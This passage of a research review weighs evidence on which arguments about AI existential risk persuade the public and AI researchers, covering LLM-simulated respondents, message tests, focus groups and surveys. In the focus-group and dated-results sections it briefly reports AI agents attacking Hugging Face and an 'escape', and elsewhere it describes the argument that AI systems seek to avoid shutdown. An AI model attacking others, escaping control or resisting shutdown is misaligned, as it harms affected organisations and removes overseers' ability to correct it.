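Later evidence is less encouraging about the size of effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment on how accurate people think information is, but the sizes varied from model to model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar comparisons. In the largest, covering 156 studies, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with people. This is the worst kind of error for a group with ten similar arguments, because a simulation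 would show a winner even when there was none.

Simulated students are also a poor guide to what real students think before they read anything. For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center had Claude Opus 4.6 answer nearly 300 questions as if it were the members of Pew's own survey panel. The simulated results differed from the panel's by 12 percentage points on average. A quarter of Americans had heard a lot about data centres, but only 3 per cent of the simulated ones had. In a test on some of the questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is, and Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate.

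Like a wish to please the researcher, errors of this kind cancel out when the group compares two texts, provided they affect both equally. The lack of variety among simulated respondents is more damaging. On nearly half of Pew's questions, there was at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98 per cent of simulated respondents thought China gains more than America from trade between the two countries, 56 points more than among real people. If simulated students' answers vary too little, the experiment will seem far more precise than it is. Simulations also turn tendencies into stereotypes, so one might well report that every religious student prefers the argument about past generations.

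Jung and An come closest to the group's problem, because they asked models to choose between texts that had already been tested on real people. They used 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines. The two headlines in each pair were for the same article and had clearly different click rates. A small model was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, was right 72.1 per cent of the time. When Jung and An trained the small model on the results of earlier Upworthy tests, it reached 86.5 per cent. Before that training, it had favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks.

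Both researchers work for a company, Sigmine, and the pairs exclude close calls, which are common among arguments. Still, 72 per cent is better than Broockman and colleagues' political practitioners managed, though on a different task. Reaching 86.5 per cent took thousands of past tests on one site's readers, and nobody has such an archive yet for arguments about existential risk. Success at predicting clicks may also not extend to careers. When the researchers tried to predict how long people watched videos instead, no model using only text did much better than chance.

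Two other papers help to show how informative a model's guess is. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) finds that models seem to predict the results of economic programmes better than averages of earlier studies do, though the two sets of programmes differ. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many real observations a statistical model would need to predict as well as a language model does. The estimates ranged from about 20 for people's hourly wages to about 600 for whether they own a home. Neither outcome resembles signing up for a course, but even 600 is far below the 2,200 students per group that the experiment needs.

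Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploring, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of many designs to try on people. For testing a hypothesis, they recommend statistical calibration, which combines human and simulated data. The group would run its experiment on real students, use the model to predict each of those students' answers, and then generate answers for many more simulated students. It would then correct the simulated results by the average gap between the real and predicted answers, which measures the model's bias. The better the model predicts individuals, the fewer real students the group needs. If its predictions correlate with students' real answers at 0.3, the group can recruit at most 9 per cent fewer students, and at 0.6, at most 36 per cent fewer. A rare action such as signing up is hard to predict for any one person, so the reduction would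 probably be small.

Models may be more useful as writers. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) split 480 smokers into five groups. Four groups each saw a different set of anti-smoking messages, the fifth saw a control, and all four sets got higher ratings than the control. That shows only that the texts were good enough to rate well. Texts for the group's purpose would also have to keep the argument's premises intact, so somebody has to check that, for example, "could kill" hasn't become "will kill".

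Fifty wordings from one model may also be less varied than they look. If the effects of any two of them correlate at 0.5, using five wordings reduces the variance due to wording to 60 per cent of its level with a single wording, compared with 20 per cent if the five were independent. Using a hundred correlated wordings would still leave slightly more than half of the variance. The group would do better to collect a few texts from each of several people and several models.

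## What have tests on the general public found?

Researchers have tested names, slogans, headlines and articles about existential risk on the general public, but they have seldom compared one argument with another. They have measured liking, worry and willingness to sign a petition rather than career plans, because hardly anyone in a general sample of adults is about to change career. Recruiters can learn from the results what people new to the subject find appealing and what they find hard to believe, but not which argument would persuade them to work in the field.

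### Names and short descriptions

In the three pilot studies Rethink Priorities published in 2024, people rated on a seven-point scale how much they liked or disliked various causes and ideas.

In one study, about 1,400 American adults rated movements that promote giving resources to eight causes. For each cause separately, respondents were randomly shown either a moderate description or a more controversial one, so about 700 people rated each text. The moderate text on AI was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. Only the moderate text names a remedy, so the two differ in more than the word "extinction".

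Across the eight causes, Americans generally liked the controversial texts less, but the size of the gap varied widely. They liked reducing the suffering of farmed animals much more than ending factory farming. A text on pandemics that mentioned man-made diseases and the possible destruction of humanity did about as well as one about strengthening health systems. Rethink Priorities suggests that COVID-19 may have made such warnings seem less alarmist.

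Another study tested names and descriptions separately. It randomly assigned about 2,100 Americans to see only names, only descriptions, or both. Longtermism did worst in all three groups. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well as a name, only just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving", while "existential security" did rather badly. Most names scored lower alone than with a description because more people gave a neutral answer, presumably not knowing what the names meant. Longtermism also came last among people who saw only descriptions, so unfamiliarity with the name doesn't explain its result. But its description was more abstract than the others. Those for the risk-reduction fields listed pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technologies, whereas the one for longtermism mentioned no dangers, only a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away".

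In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated seven causes and ideas, each presented with its name and a description. AI safety scored 6.00 out of 7. The table compares it with three of the others.

| | Average liking | Share of people expected to like AI safety more |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

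AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction were nearly tied. Longtermism scored much lower, at 4.75, but that is still above the midpoint of 4, so the average respondent liked it slightly. British respondents were also most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety, and least interested in longtermism. They liked pandemic preparedness, but few wanted to learn about it, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics.

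The same people rated all seven items, and David Moss points out that this encourages them to compare the items, so longtermism might score higher or lower if people rated it alone.

None of these texts gives any reasons. The description of longtermism states a conclusion without any of the premises that might lead a reader to accept it. People might respond quite differently to Ord's point that a younger brother's life matters as much as an older one's.

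### Last of six themes

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a discouraging result for anyone who wants to open with extinction. The study, from the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to mobilise the public on AI, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In this MaxDiff test, each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing from four messages each time the one that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

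The jobs theme ranked first and the children theme second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score.

The result for jobs fits other evidence. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, held by 64 per cent overall. Anthropic sells AI, but it would have had little reason to invent this finding.

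Each message in the Seismic ranking appeared about 3,500 times, so chance in people's answers isn't a serious problem. But MaxDiff ranks messages only against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages work. Suppose 4 per cent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 10 per cent after a message about extinction and 12 per cent after one about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs despite more than doubling the number of signatures. The researchers conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize" people, but they can't know that because they had no control message.

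The theme averages also depend heavily on individual texts. People strongly disliked one of the three messages on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the average for mental health rises to zero, which means people pick the theme as best and worst equally often. Three different texts about extinction might have changed that theme's average too, though probably not enough to move it past jobs.

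The paper's abstract also overstates the result. It ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, the age group that includes most undergraduates, it came fourth of six, which is still low.

Even though jobs did best as a theme in comparisons of messages, it may not move people to act, for example by writing to their representatives. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

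The researchers had reasons to expect this result. An earlier Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in five countries had pointed to jobs and children as promising themes, and the paper presents the message test as validation of its case. But the researchers also say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so the result goes against their own taste. That makes deliberate bias less likely, but people who expect a text to fail may not write the best version of it.

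Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low rank of existential risk by saying that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they infer all this from research on other subjects. The explanation about death fits their evidence badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and the AI stories they say most interested the public were about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

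Lack of personal experience seems a better explanation. The researchers use it to explain an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did influence opinion. Many viewers could remember bombed cities. By the same reasoning, messages about an AI catastrophe should be more persuasive once something has happened that readers can picture.

### How AI safety can win one test and lose another

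British respondents liked AI safety best of seven options, while Americans put AI's existential risk last of six. Both results could be true of the same person, since someone can like one cause best and still be more likely to act on another.

The British respondents were asked about AI safety alongside causes such as longtermism, effective giving and climate action. The Americans could put jobs or children ahead of existential risk, but the British did not have those options. The British also said what they liked, which requires only that they approve of somebody doing the work, whereas the Americans said what would make them act themselves.

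The texts differ too. A person who reads about "AI safety" may think of a chatbot that harms a child or a program that takes over an office job, but a message about human extinction can't be read that way. Some of the 6.00 may therefore come from the same concerns that beat existential risk in the Seismic test.

A group choosing a name can learn something from Rethink Priorities' ratings, and one that wants strangers to write to Congress can learn something from Seismic's ranking. But a visitor to a careers page is deciding whether to stay on the page, rather than choosing between extinction and children's safety. Neither study measured whether people would stay or leave.

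### Fear, hope and a remedy

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One then covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the last moved from fear to hope.

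The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2 per cent of people called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 9 per cent of those who read the frightening article. If the groups were the same size, that is about 6 people compared with 27, a difference of 7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.6.

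All three articles increased support for regulating AI through a federal agency, compared with the control group. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the other two, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who read either the frightening or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months, but these effects were fairly small.

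Roniger also asked people what they had felt and how credible they found the article. People who felt more fear gave higher estimates of the risk, but readers found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect. The hopeful article increased support for regulation partly because readers believed that regulation would work. This part of the analysis is weaker because she randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings. People who were already worried may have felt more fear whatever they read.

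Because the study used only one article for each tone, it is also uncertain whether tone made the difference. The hopeful article reported efforts to reduce the danger, so it also suggested that the risk is tractable, a reason for support that the frightening article lacked. A hopeful article that didn't mention those efforts might not have increased support for regulation. Roniger acknowledges other weaknesses, such as testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and advises caution.

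A reader who thinks the risk is high may still oppose government action. Discussing her results, Roniger says that Republicans already perceive more risk from AI but support regulating it less. An organisation that wants them to support regulation would gain little by frightening them further.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* comes closer to comparing arguments. He chose four texts, each making a different case that AI is dangerous, and had 25 people read each one. Of the 100 participants, 20 were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 online for $125.71. After reading, participants said whether the text had made them less concerned (scored −1), had not changed their concern (0), or had made them slightly, moderately or much more concerned (1 to 3).

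| Text | Average change in concern | "Much more concerned" | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about gradually losing control to AI | 1.88 | 36% | 4 min 11 s |
| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 24% | 1 min 37 s |
| Superintelligence, explained through an eight-year-old | 1.36 | 8% | 3 min 11 s |
| AI takes its goals literally and seeks the means to achieve them | 1.24 | 16% | 3 min 5 s |

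If the four texts were equally effective, differences at least this large would arise about 18 per cent of the time. The story also took the longest to read, so its lead, if real, might be due to its length or form as much as its argument.

Overall, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned, and Wilson concludes that public opinion on AI risk is highly tractable. But he had no control group, and his question offered three answers for people who had become more concerned and only one for people who had become less concerned. In AI Impacts' poll, only 20 per cent of readers raised their estimate of the risk. Concern and estimated probability are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of Wilson's participants said they were more concerned out of politeness.

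The two polls also had different results for the argument from expert opinion. It was the worst argument at raising estimates in AI Impacts' poll but came second in Wilson's, perhaps because Wilson didn't ask readers for a number, which they could have lowered towards the experts' estimate.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction objection is that talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

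They showed participants five headlines with opening lines, either all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

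If the critics are right, the headlines about extinction should lower the ratings of immediate harms.

| Effect of existential risk headlines | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
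| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The earlier experiment is the first experiment for capability and the second experiment for likelihood and impact.

The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of those harms, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this fall, and its reported p-value suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The paper's title slightly overstates these mixed results, but they do make a large distracting effect on readers implausible.

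Distraction is a claim about limited attention, so asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk would be a harder test than asking them to rate each separately. The first two experiments included a ranking, but the paper's main analysis relies on the ratings.

Critics also worry about what newspapers, funders and governments focus on, which experiments on individual readers can't settle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats the result as evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

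The ratings also help explain why existential risk does badly with the public. In the third experiment, people rated AI as less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and rated existential risks as less likely. They gave both kinds of risk about the same impact. It would be strange if people thought extinction was no worse than biased decisions, so a ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference. But if they doubt that the catastrophe will happen, they lack a factual reason to worry about it.

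That would explain why Roniger's frightening article lost credibility, and perhaps why a threat without a precedent ranked behind jobs. It suggests that existential risk messages could improve by pointing to something that has already happened.

### After the Hugging Face incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups held soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, to show researchers which passages they respond to. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

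In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which it reports had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw the dangers as implausible scaremongering.

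This is weak evidence. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and people weren't randomly assigned to scripts. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Either change could have made the whole script more believable. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the same script with the chief executives' warnings, with the incident, or with neither.

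Still, the result makes sense given Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people doubt existential risks are likely, and Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that people need something concrete to refer to. It doesn't show that expert testimony in general has stopped working, because a chief executive warning about his own product is an unusually awkward example of an expert.

A recruiter who picks the most common fear from an opinion poll may end up with an argument that readers think applies only to other people. In Anthropic's survey, dependence on AI for thinking was the second most common fear, at 56 per cent. Yet the claim that AI makes people dumber didn't move Engagious' participants, because those who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about children.

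Engagious recommends a script that begins with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to Hugging Face, then to future catastrophes, and ends with specific regulations. This combines the themes that won Seismic's test with the one that lost. Nobody seems to have compared this order with one that starts with future catastrophes, so opening with present problems may add nothing.

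Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so support for a policy is weak evidence that an argument about extinction has persuaded anyone. Somebody might want a "kill switch" for AI because they worry about jobs, or because it seems a sensible precaution. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation", which fits Roniger's remark about Republicans.

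*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March. It measures how the whole event changed the views of people who had chosen to attend, so it can't separate the effects of individual arguments. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether human-like language about AI changes readers' views. One group instead reads a set of "Doomsday" articles about severe risks, to check that a single reading session can shift opinion at all. Any shift in that group would be an effect of the whole set of articles.

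### Which older results may be out of date

Results that depended on people's disbelief are the most likely to be out of date after the events of 2026. Hoes and Gilardi collected their ratings of likelihood in 2024, and Seismic ran its test in October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Both may now understate how seriously people take a warning about AI. Roniger's finding that a frightening article loses credibility may also no longer hold, because a writer could now describe an actual escape instead of a hypothetical one.

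But most of Engagious' participants knew nothing about the incident a month after it happened. So the public may have changed less than the material that message writers can use. If Seismic repeated its test with the same three texts on existential risk, those texts might well come last again. A text about what the agents did could rank higher, even if readers' opinions haven't changed since 2025.

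Such a text would also need more careful checking than earlier ones. Readers horrified by the story may infer the end of humanity from an attack on one company, and a dial doesn't record whether they made that inference.

Longtermism is probably still the least popular of the ideas that Rethink Priorities tested, because the attack gives nobody a new reason to care about people thousands of years from now. AI safety scored 6.00 out of 7, but it is harder to guess how it would score today. The phrase may now sound more urgent, or it may remind people of companies that failed to make AI safe.

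Reading five headlines in one sitting in 2024 didn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. Months of real news about dangerous AI might make them care less, or might make them worry more about everything AI does, as small increases in several of Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would suggest.

A result can also become less reliable over time without any new event. Americans may have tolerated talk of a pandemic destroying humanity because they remembered COVID-19. If so, that tolerance may already be fading, and an organisation that relies on the 2024 rating for a leaflet about engineered diseases should test the text again.

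## What is known about people who could do the work?

In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next year, the Harvard Undergraduate Association polled 273 students on the same statement, and about 40 per cent agreed. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares quote both polls in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but the polls took place at different times and the students who answered may not have been typical of Harvard.

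A recruiter who judged students' views from the national poll would therefore have been badly wrong. This doesn't show that arguments work differently on students. The students who disagreed may never have thought about the subject, in which case an argument could change many of their minds, or they may have already heard the arguments and rejected them. Only a test on students could show which is true.

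### Why public results may not carry over

Suppose each group in an experiment on the general public has 1,000 people, only ten of whom could plausibly move into the field. If an argument raises interest by 6 points among the other 990 and lowers it by 20 points among those ten, average interest still rises by 5.7 points. The researchers would report that the argument worked, but recruiters who used it would discourage the people they wanted to recruit.

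Researchers differ from the public in ways that could produce such a result. They can check technical claims, and they have to give something up to act on the conclusion. A voter who agrees that AI is dangerous can sign a petition in a minute, but a doctoral student may have to drop a thesis topic and find another supervisor. The theme that did best in Seismic's test on the public, job losses, would be an odd reason to give that student because it doesn't suggest what to study instead.

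They may also trust different messengers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 people who had published at the main AI conferences, found that they placed high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in national militaries and Facebook. A warning from a general might therefore persuade them less than one from a scientific academy, though the survey didn't test this. It also found that a strong majority already thought AI safety research should have priority.

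Some findings about adults in general should carry over to potential recruits better than others. If adults in general can't tell what "existential security" means, first-year students probably can't either. But how arguments rank in persuasiveness depends on what each audience already believes and what is holding it back, so rankings from other audiences are the findings a recruiter can least safely rely on.

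Arguments are hard to test on people who could do the work, mainly because few of them reply to invitations. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. AI Impacts got a similar rate from its much longer list. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two texts takes about 780 people, or 7,800 invitations at that response rate. Testing ten arguments and a control message would take 43,000 invitations, more than twice the number of addresses AI Impacts had. The same researchers also can't be asked again every month.

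The few who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers care about existential risk, and 20 per cent of them reply, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The overall response rate is then about 10 per cent, and 59 per cent of the replies come from people who care. Random assignment would still allow a fair comparison of two texts among those who replied, but it wouldn't show how those who didn't reply would have reacted.

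Students are easier to reach, through lectures and campus mailing lists, than mid-career professionals such as lawyers or civil servants, for whom there is often no list. But students who attend a meeting about existential risk have already shown some interest. Nearly all the studies of potential recruits concern AI. Comparable work on virologists or arms-control specialists seems to be lacking, and their objections may be quite different from those found in the AI studies.

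### What AI researchers said they wanted

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading conferences, to go through eight introductions to AI safety, some of them articles and others talks with transcripts. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

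Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* came first on all three. The researchers generally preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers. They liked Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI least, and Ajeya Cotra's article on why alignment could be hard also did poorly, although effective altruists tend to think highly of both. In their comments, the researchers often objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence.

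Field quotes Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety and a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The philosophical approach considers very advanced systems in the limit, and allows thought experiments that would be implausible with current technology. The ratings fit a preference for the engineering approach. But a commenter on the results pointed out that the better-liked pieces were also less forceful about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred them because they made weaker claims. The commenter suggested asking researchers how far each piece had shifted their views, which would have been a better test than the ratings.

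The pilot has other weaknesses. Participants read all eight items in a specified order, so Carlsmith's talk might have done better if they had read it first. Gates, who ran the study, also gave one of the talks, which came second on liking and informativeness, and participants may have hesitated to criticise it. The results are a reasonable guide to tone when writing for machine learning researchers, but they are weak evidence about which premise would change their minds.

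Gates had learned more about the premises from long interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences, and five came through recommendations. Gates first put to them the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. A second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited in pursuing their goals.

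The researchers were split on both arguments. Many who rejected the first thought that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch faults before release, or that humans have conflicting aims too and the world survives. People who accepted either argument usually also thought advanced AI would arrive at some point. Of the 30 who said at some stage that it never would, nine later gave an estimate of when it might, so some of the scepticism was not very firm.

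Gates asked 55 interviewees about working on alignment, and 13 of them (24 per cent) were potentially interested. But Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. If none of the 42 interviewees who weren't asked would have been interested, the share among all 97 is 13 per cent. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested tended to say that they had other priorities and skills, that they weren't at the forefront of the relevant research, or that they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

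So these people mostly named obstacles to do with personal fit, tractability and evidence. But nobody had given them a moral argument, so the interviews can't show that one would have failed.

Other surveys of people already somewhat interested are consistent with this. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examines answers that AI Safety Support collected in early 2021. Academics mainly wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. One of the survey's organisers estimates that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so they are not representative of researchers in general. She also remembers that a substantial fraction asked for help that already existed. A link to that help would probably have been more useful to them than any argument.

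In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the same analysis finds more concern among researchers with five years' experience or less, among those who had studied in North America, and among those who had thought a lot about human-level AI. These patterns might help a recruiter decide whom to approach. Worried people have more reason to think about human-level AI, so the last pattern doesn't show that thinking about it causes concern. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which looks for similar patterns in the 97 interviews, describes more than 40 hours spent on dozens of graphs and correlations. With so many comparisons and so few people, some patterns will be due to chance.

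### A lasting effect, but of what?

Gates contacted the interviewees again after five to six months, and 95 per cent responded. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are impressive for a single conversation, and the delay makes it less likely that people were only being polite to an interviewer in front of them.

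But "a lasting effect" could be in either direction. A researcher who came away with better reasons for dismissing the alignment problem could truthfully have answered yes. A new action might be reading a paper rather than changing research field. And because Gates adapted each conversation to the person, we can't tell whether people were influenced by an argument or by an hour of attention from somebody who took their objections seriously.

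The interviews are also dated, since even the follow-up took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. At the time, 76 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. A recruiter today would meet far fewer researchers who are entirely new to the subject.

Even so, people who have heard of a field may not know its arguments. A survey by Field asked 111 experts, including academics, engineers and about ten AI safety researchers, how well they knew several ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract overstates the experts' ignorance by reporting that only 21 per cent "had heard of" the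 idea.

Respondents also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
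| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Altogether, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. These views are consistent, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated but still worth attention. The overlap does mean that agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a very weak sign that somebody might work on the problem.

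People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching the basic ideas would be a good way to recruit. But the correlation is only −0.23, and the sample includes safety researchers, who know these ideas best and worry most. That small group could produce much of the correlation by itself. It's also unclear whether the unfamiliarity or the scepticism comes first, because people who find the early arguments silly stop reading and never learn the vocabulary.

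### Do arguments move people who know the subject?

Field's survey could have settled part of this, because it included a randomised experiment. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four texts. The first was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of aligning AI. The second was Bill Joy's older warning, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which concentrates on other technologies. The third was a vivid near-term scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The control was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

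Readers' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. Field thinks the small changes suggest that experts hold firmly to one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may fail to control.

The experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, two texts would have to differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is about a full step on the five-point scale, and few leaflets have an effect that large. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce this to about half a step, which is still large. So the result rules out only a very large advantage for one text. The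 texts also differed from one another in author, style and date as well as argument, and the control's subject, malicious use, could itself have worried people.

This seems to be the closest thing to a randomised comparison of arguments among people who could do the work. Some of the readers' comments resemble those in the 2022 pilot. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending a trend line into the future. People who build statistical models for a living may be especially quick to notice careless extrapolation.

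Kestin and Soares's study found a larger effect but had no control group. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. After a 13-minute talk, Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

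Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the average probability rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent. The table shows the changes in probability by how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
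|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

It makes sense that an introduction to the arguments would most affect people who hadn't heard them. But the fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, and is about as large as it would be if each had moved down one answer option. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they call the evidence for a real decline weak.

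Another problem is that they asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new and persuasive points might have concluded that they had known little before, while someone who was unmoved might have felt that they already knew it all. The event could therefore have helped to create the pattern in the table. Asking before the event would have avoided this.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 6-point rise was due to the arguments. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down, which is much too lopsided to be random wavering. But people knew what the speaker hoped for, and they were sitting among others who mostly agreed with him. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree but don't remove it. If more people had wanted seats than the hall could hold, assigning the seats by lottery would have created a control group with almost no extra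 effort.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey. They may have left because they were in a hurry or because they were unconvinced. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was 4.4 points. The audience was also self-selected, and its typical member put the risk at around 50 per cent before Soares spoke.

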